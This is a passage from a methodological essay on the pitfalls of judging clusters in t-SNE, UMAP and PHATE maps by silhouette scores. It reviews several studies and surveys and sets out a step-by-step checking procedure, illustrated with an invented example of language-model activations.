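Some studies go further and use the map to define the groups they analyse. *Understanding Large-Scale HPC System Behavior Through Cluster-Based Visual Analytics* (Austin, Shilpika and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for monitoring supercomputers. The tool uses PCA to summarise each machine's readings over time and UMAP to map the machines. It then uses k-means to divide the map into groups, which the user compares.

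The user sets the number of clusters, and k-means always returns that many. The default is four. On one map of 1,600 machines, the researchers saw four large clusters and two smaller ones, and set k-means to five.

Austin and colleagues defend their choice of UMAP partly with cluster scores.

| Data | Silhouette, PCA | Silhouette, UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Performance logs, 195 machines | 0.418 | 0.755 |
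| Environment logs, 1,600 machines | 0.940 | 0.692 |

On the environment logs, PCA has better silhouette, Davies–Bouldin and Calinski–Harabasz values than UMAP, so they are wrong to write that UMAP substantially outperforms purely linear methods on all the cluster measures. Their visual comparison of methods is also circular. They coloured the machines by the clusters that k-means found on the UMAP map, kept those colours on every other map, and observed that UMAP separated the colours best.

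The better evidence for the tool comes from records that don't depend on the map. An operator's logbook listed six machines that had stopped responding. Five were in the same cluster and had unusual readings, while the sixth was in another cluster and looked normal. In the environment logs, one cluster consisted of machines that had no work assigned, according to the job records. These checks suggest the groups are useful for finding faults, whatever their silhouette scores.

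### Choosing a map by its score

A researcher who draws many maps and keeps the one with the highest score will overstate the separation, even if every map is equally good. Suppose the silhouette scores for maps of the same data are normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will average 0.36 across 5 independent runs, 0.39 across 20, and 0.43 across 100.

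Searching over methods and settings adds a bias that more runs can't average out, because some choices consistently produce tighter clusters. UMAP had a higher silhouette score than t-SNE on eight of the nine datasets Wang and colleagues used. Neg-t-SNE, a version of t-SNE with UMAP's negative sampling, scored 0.48 on the digits, while ordinary t-SNE scored 0.35.

The tighter map can also be less faithful. On the digits, Böhm and colleagues' UMAP-like version of t-SNE kept far fewer neighbours than ordinary t-SNE, yet anyone choosing by silhouette score would pick it. The bias towards tight maps is worse if the groups also come from a clustering algorithm run on the map, since the algorithm picks out groups that are compact there.

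Software can automate this selection. Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that some existing methods use the silhouette score to choose a map's settings. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (Susam and Mu, 2026), a language model adjusted the settings over up to ten rounds. In each round, the model received the map, its silhouette score, several measures of faithfulness, and two cluster trees, one computed from the original data and one from the map.

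Susam and Mu warn that clustering scores assume the data form discrete groups and penalise gradients and continuous paths. A search guided only by the silhouette score could therefore split a gradual progression into separate clusters. The measures of faithfulness and the tree from the original data make this less likely. But a silhouette score that was used to choose a map is not independent evidence of clusters.

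### What surveys of practice found

Two surveys suggest that researchers often read more from maps than the methods preserve. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that 65% compared clusters on the map and 48% gave a meaning to its axes or regions. One paper concluded that a biofuel's type mattered more than the temperature at which it burned, because the clusters for different types were further apart.

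These percentages aren't error rates, because PCA is the most common choice in several of these fields, and its axes and distances have a definite meaning. Still, Cashman and colleagues report that misinterpretation was common.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that present tools for exploring data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They used earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which tasks suit each method:

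- **Suitable for t-SNE and UMAP:** finding neighbours, clusters and outliers.
- **Better done with PCA or MDS:** comparing distances between points or clusters, comparing the density of clusters, and judging how separate labelled classes are.

Computing a silhouette score with class labels falls under the last of these tasks. Jeon and colleagues note that t-SNE and UMAP can show how much classes mix, but they exaggerate the distance between classes.

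Many papers used t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported their settings or random seeds. The pattern persisted after two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Five found it hard to choose a final map because the results varied so much with the settings. Three said they used UMAP because a less familiar method might attract criticism from peer reviewers. Some of the reviewed papers justified their choice of method by saying that it produced visually distinct clusters.

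Jeon and colleagues use "misuse" to mean a mismatch between a method and a task, and a paper with one may still reach a correct conclusion. The rates may differ in research on neural network representations, since Cashman and colleagues excluded computer science and the other survey covered only visual analysis tools.

Their conclusion about outliers also needs qualification. It relies on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE can place extreme outliers among ordinary points. The maps may help a viewer spot a point on the edge of a cluster but hide one that is far from all the others in the original data.

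### When a map score is reasonable

A map score is suitable for questions about the map itself. A designer who wants readers to tell ten coloured groups apart can use the silhouette score to compare drafts of the map. Bergam and colleagues used it this way in their test on news articles. Measures of faithfulness, such as neighbour recall, also use map coordinates but compare them with the original space.

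Clustering in ten or more dimensions, as Moon and colleagues did with PHATE, is safer than clustering on a two-dimensional map, because the method has to distort distances less when it has more dimensions.

Adding dimensions to a map fixes only the errors caused by forcing the data into two. A ten-dimensional UMAP layout uses the same affinities and objective as a two-dimensional one, so its densities and gaps are still unreliable. Reducing the data to 50 principal components before clustering preserves distances more directly, if those components capture most of the variance. Researchers should check the clusters from either method against the original data.

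### A checking procedure

In an invented example, a researcher gives a language model 200 medical questions and 200 legal questions. For each question, the researcher records the last token's vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer. The best of ten UMAP maps of these vectors shows two separate groups of points, with a silhouette score of 0.71, and the researcher claims that the model represents the two kinds of question as separate clusters.

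This claim could mean that a classifier can tell the two kinds apart, that few questions lie between them, or that the distance between the groups is large compared with the variation inside them. These are different properties, so the researcher should decide which one they mean before calculating anything.

The silhouette score can be computed from distances in the original space, without the map. Suppose two questions of the same kind are typically 10 apart, and two questions of different kinds are typically 10.77 apart. The score is then (10.77 − 10)/10.77, or about 0.07. Most of the distance between two questions comes from something other than their kind, so the groups are not far apart relative to their internal variation.

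There could still be a clean gap between them. The squared distances are 100 and 116, and the difference of 16 is the squared distance between the two group averages, so the averages are 4 apart. Whether the groups overlap depends on how much each one varies along the line between the averages:

| How each group's variance is spread | Standard deviation along the line | Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Overlap |
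|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 4,096 dimensions | 0.11 | 36 | None |
| Evenly over 20 dimensions, including this line | 1.58 | 2.5 | About 10% on the wrong side of the midpoint |

The figures assume that each group has a bell-shaped distribution. To find out which case applies, the researcher can use half the questions to compute the line between the groups' averages, then plot where the other half fall along it. A clear dip in the middle of that plot would support the claim of a gap.

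For a claim about a PHATE map, the researcher can also compute the silhouette score from the potential distances. This removes the error from MDS but keeps the effects of k, α and t. The researcher should first check that the neighbour graph is connected, because if it has no links between the groups, the score can be close to 1 even when the groups are near each other in the original space.

**2. Comparing the score with what chance and a smooth cloud would give.** The researcher shuffles the "medical" and "legal" labels among the questions 999 times and recomputes the original-space score each time. If no shuffle reaches 0.07, random labels would produce a score that high with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If many questions share a template, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole templates instead, because near-copies aren't independent evidence.

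A higher score than shuffled labels get doesn't show that there is a gap between the groups. If points are spread evenly along a line and we label the left half "medical" and the right half "legal", the silhouette score is 0.63, compared with about 0 for shuffled labels, even though the line has no gap.

The researcher therefore also needs data with no clusters but the same overall shape. To make it, the researcher can reduce the questions to 50 principal components and draw 400 random points from a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. The researcher then runs k-means with two clusters on the real questions and on many such clouds. If the real questions score no higher than the clouds, k-means has merely cut a continuous cloud in half. Shuffling each principal component separately is useful for testing branches but won't work here, because if the questions form two clumps along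 the first component, the shuffle keeps both.

**3. The researcher varies the choices** by repeating the calculations with cosine distance, neighbouring layers and different random subsets of the questions, and by leaving out one template at a time. If the separation disappears when one template is left out, that template probably caused it.

If the map will appear in the paper, the researcher should also redraw it with several seeds and a range of settings, and report the spread of results instead of the best one. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that every UMAP run can give a slightly different plot.

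*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) describes another way to check a map's stability. Its method extends a t-SNE or UMAP map from the plotted points to the whole original space, so we can see where a slightly different input would land. If a small change to a question would move it from one island to the other, the gap between the islands is poor evidence of a gap in the data.

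**4. Test a prediction.** A linear probe can check whether the vectors distinguish medical from legal questions, but only if it is tested on questions it wasn't trained on. With 400 questions and 4,096 numbers for each, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The researcher should hold out whole templates or topics, and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. If both do equally well, the probe may be detecting vocabulary such as "doctor" and "contract".

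A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the questions form clusters or that the model uses the difference. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can add the difference between the group averages to the vector of a medical question and see whether the answer becomes more like legal advice. Adding a random vector of the same length gives a baseline. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly advises researchers to validate insights from UMAP experimentally and never take them at face value.

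**5. A paper should report everything that could change the result.** For the vectors, this includes the model, layer, token position, number of questions, templates and any scaling or PCA. For the scores, it includes the distance measure, the source of the labels and the results from shuffled and structureless data. For the map, it includes the method and software version, every setting, the starting positions, the seeds and the number of maps drawn before choosing one.

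Suppose the score of 0.07 is higher than the score of every shuffle, the real questions score no higher than the Gaussian clouds, and the probe is 90% accurate on unseen templates, well above the word-based classifier. The researcher can then report that this layer carries information about the kind of question beyond the words it uses. The results don't support the original claim of separate clusters, and the map's score of 0.71 shouldn't appear as evidence for it.
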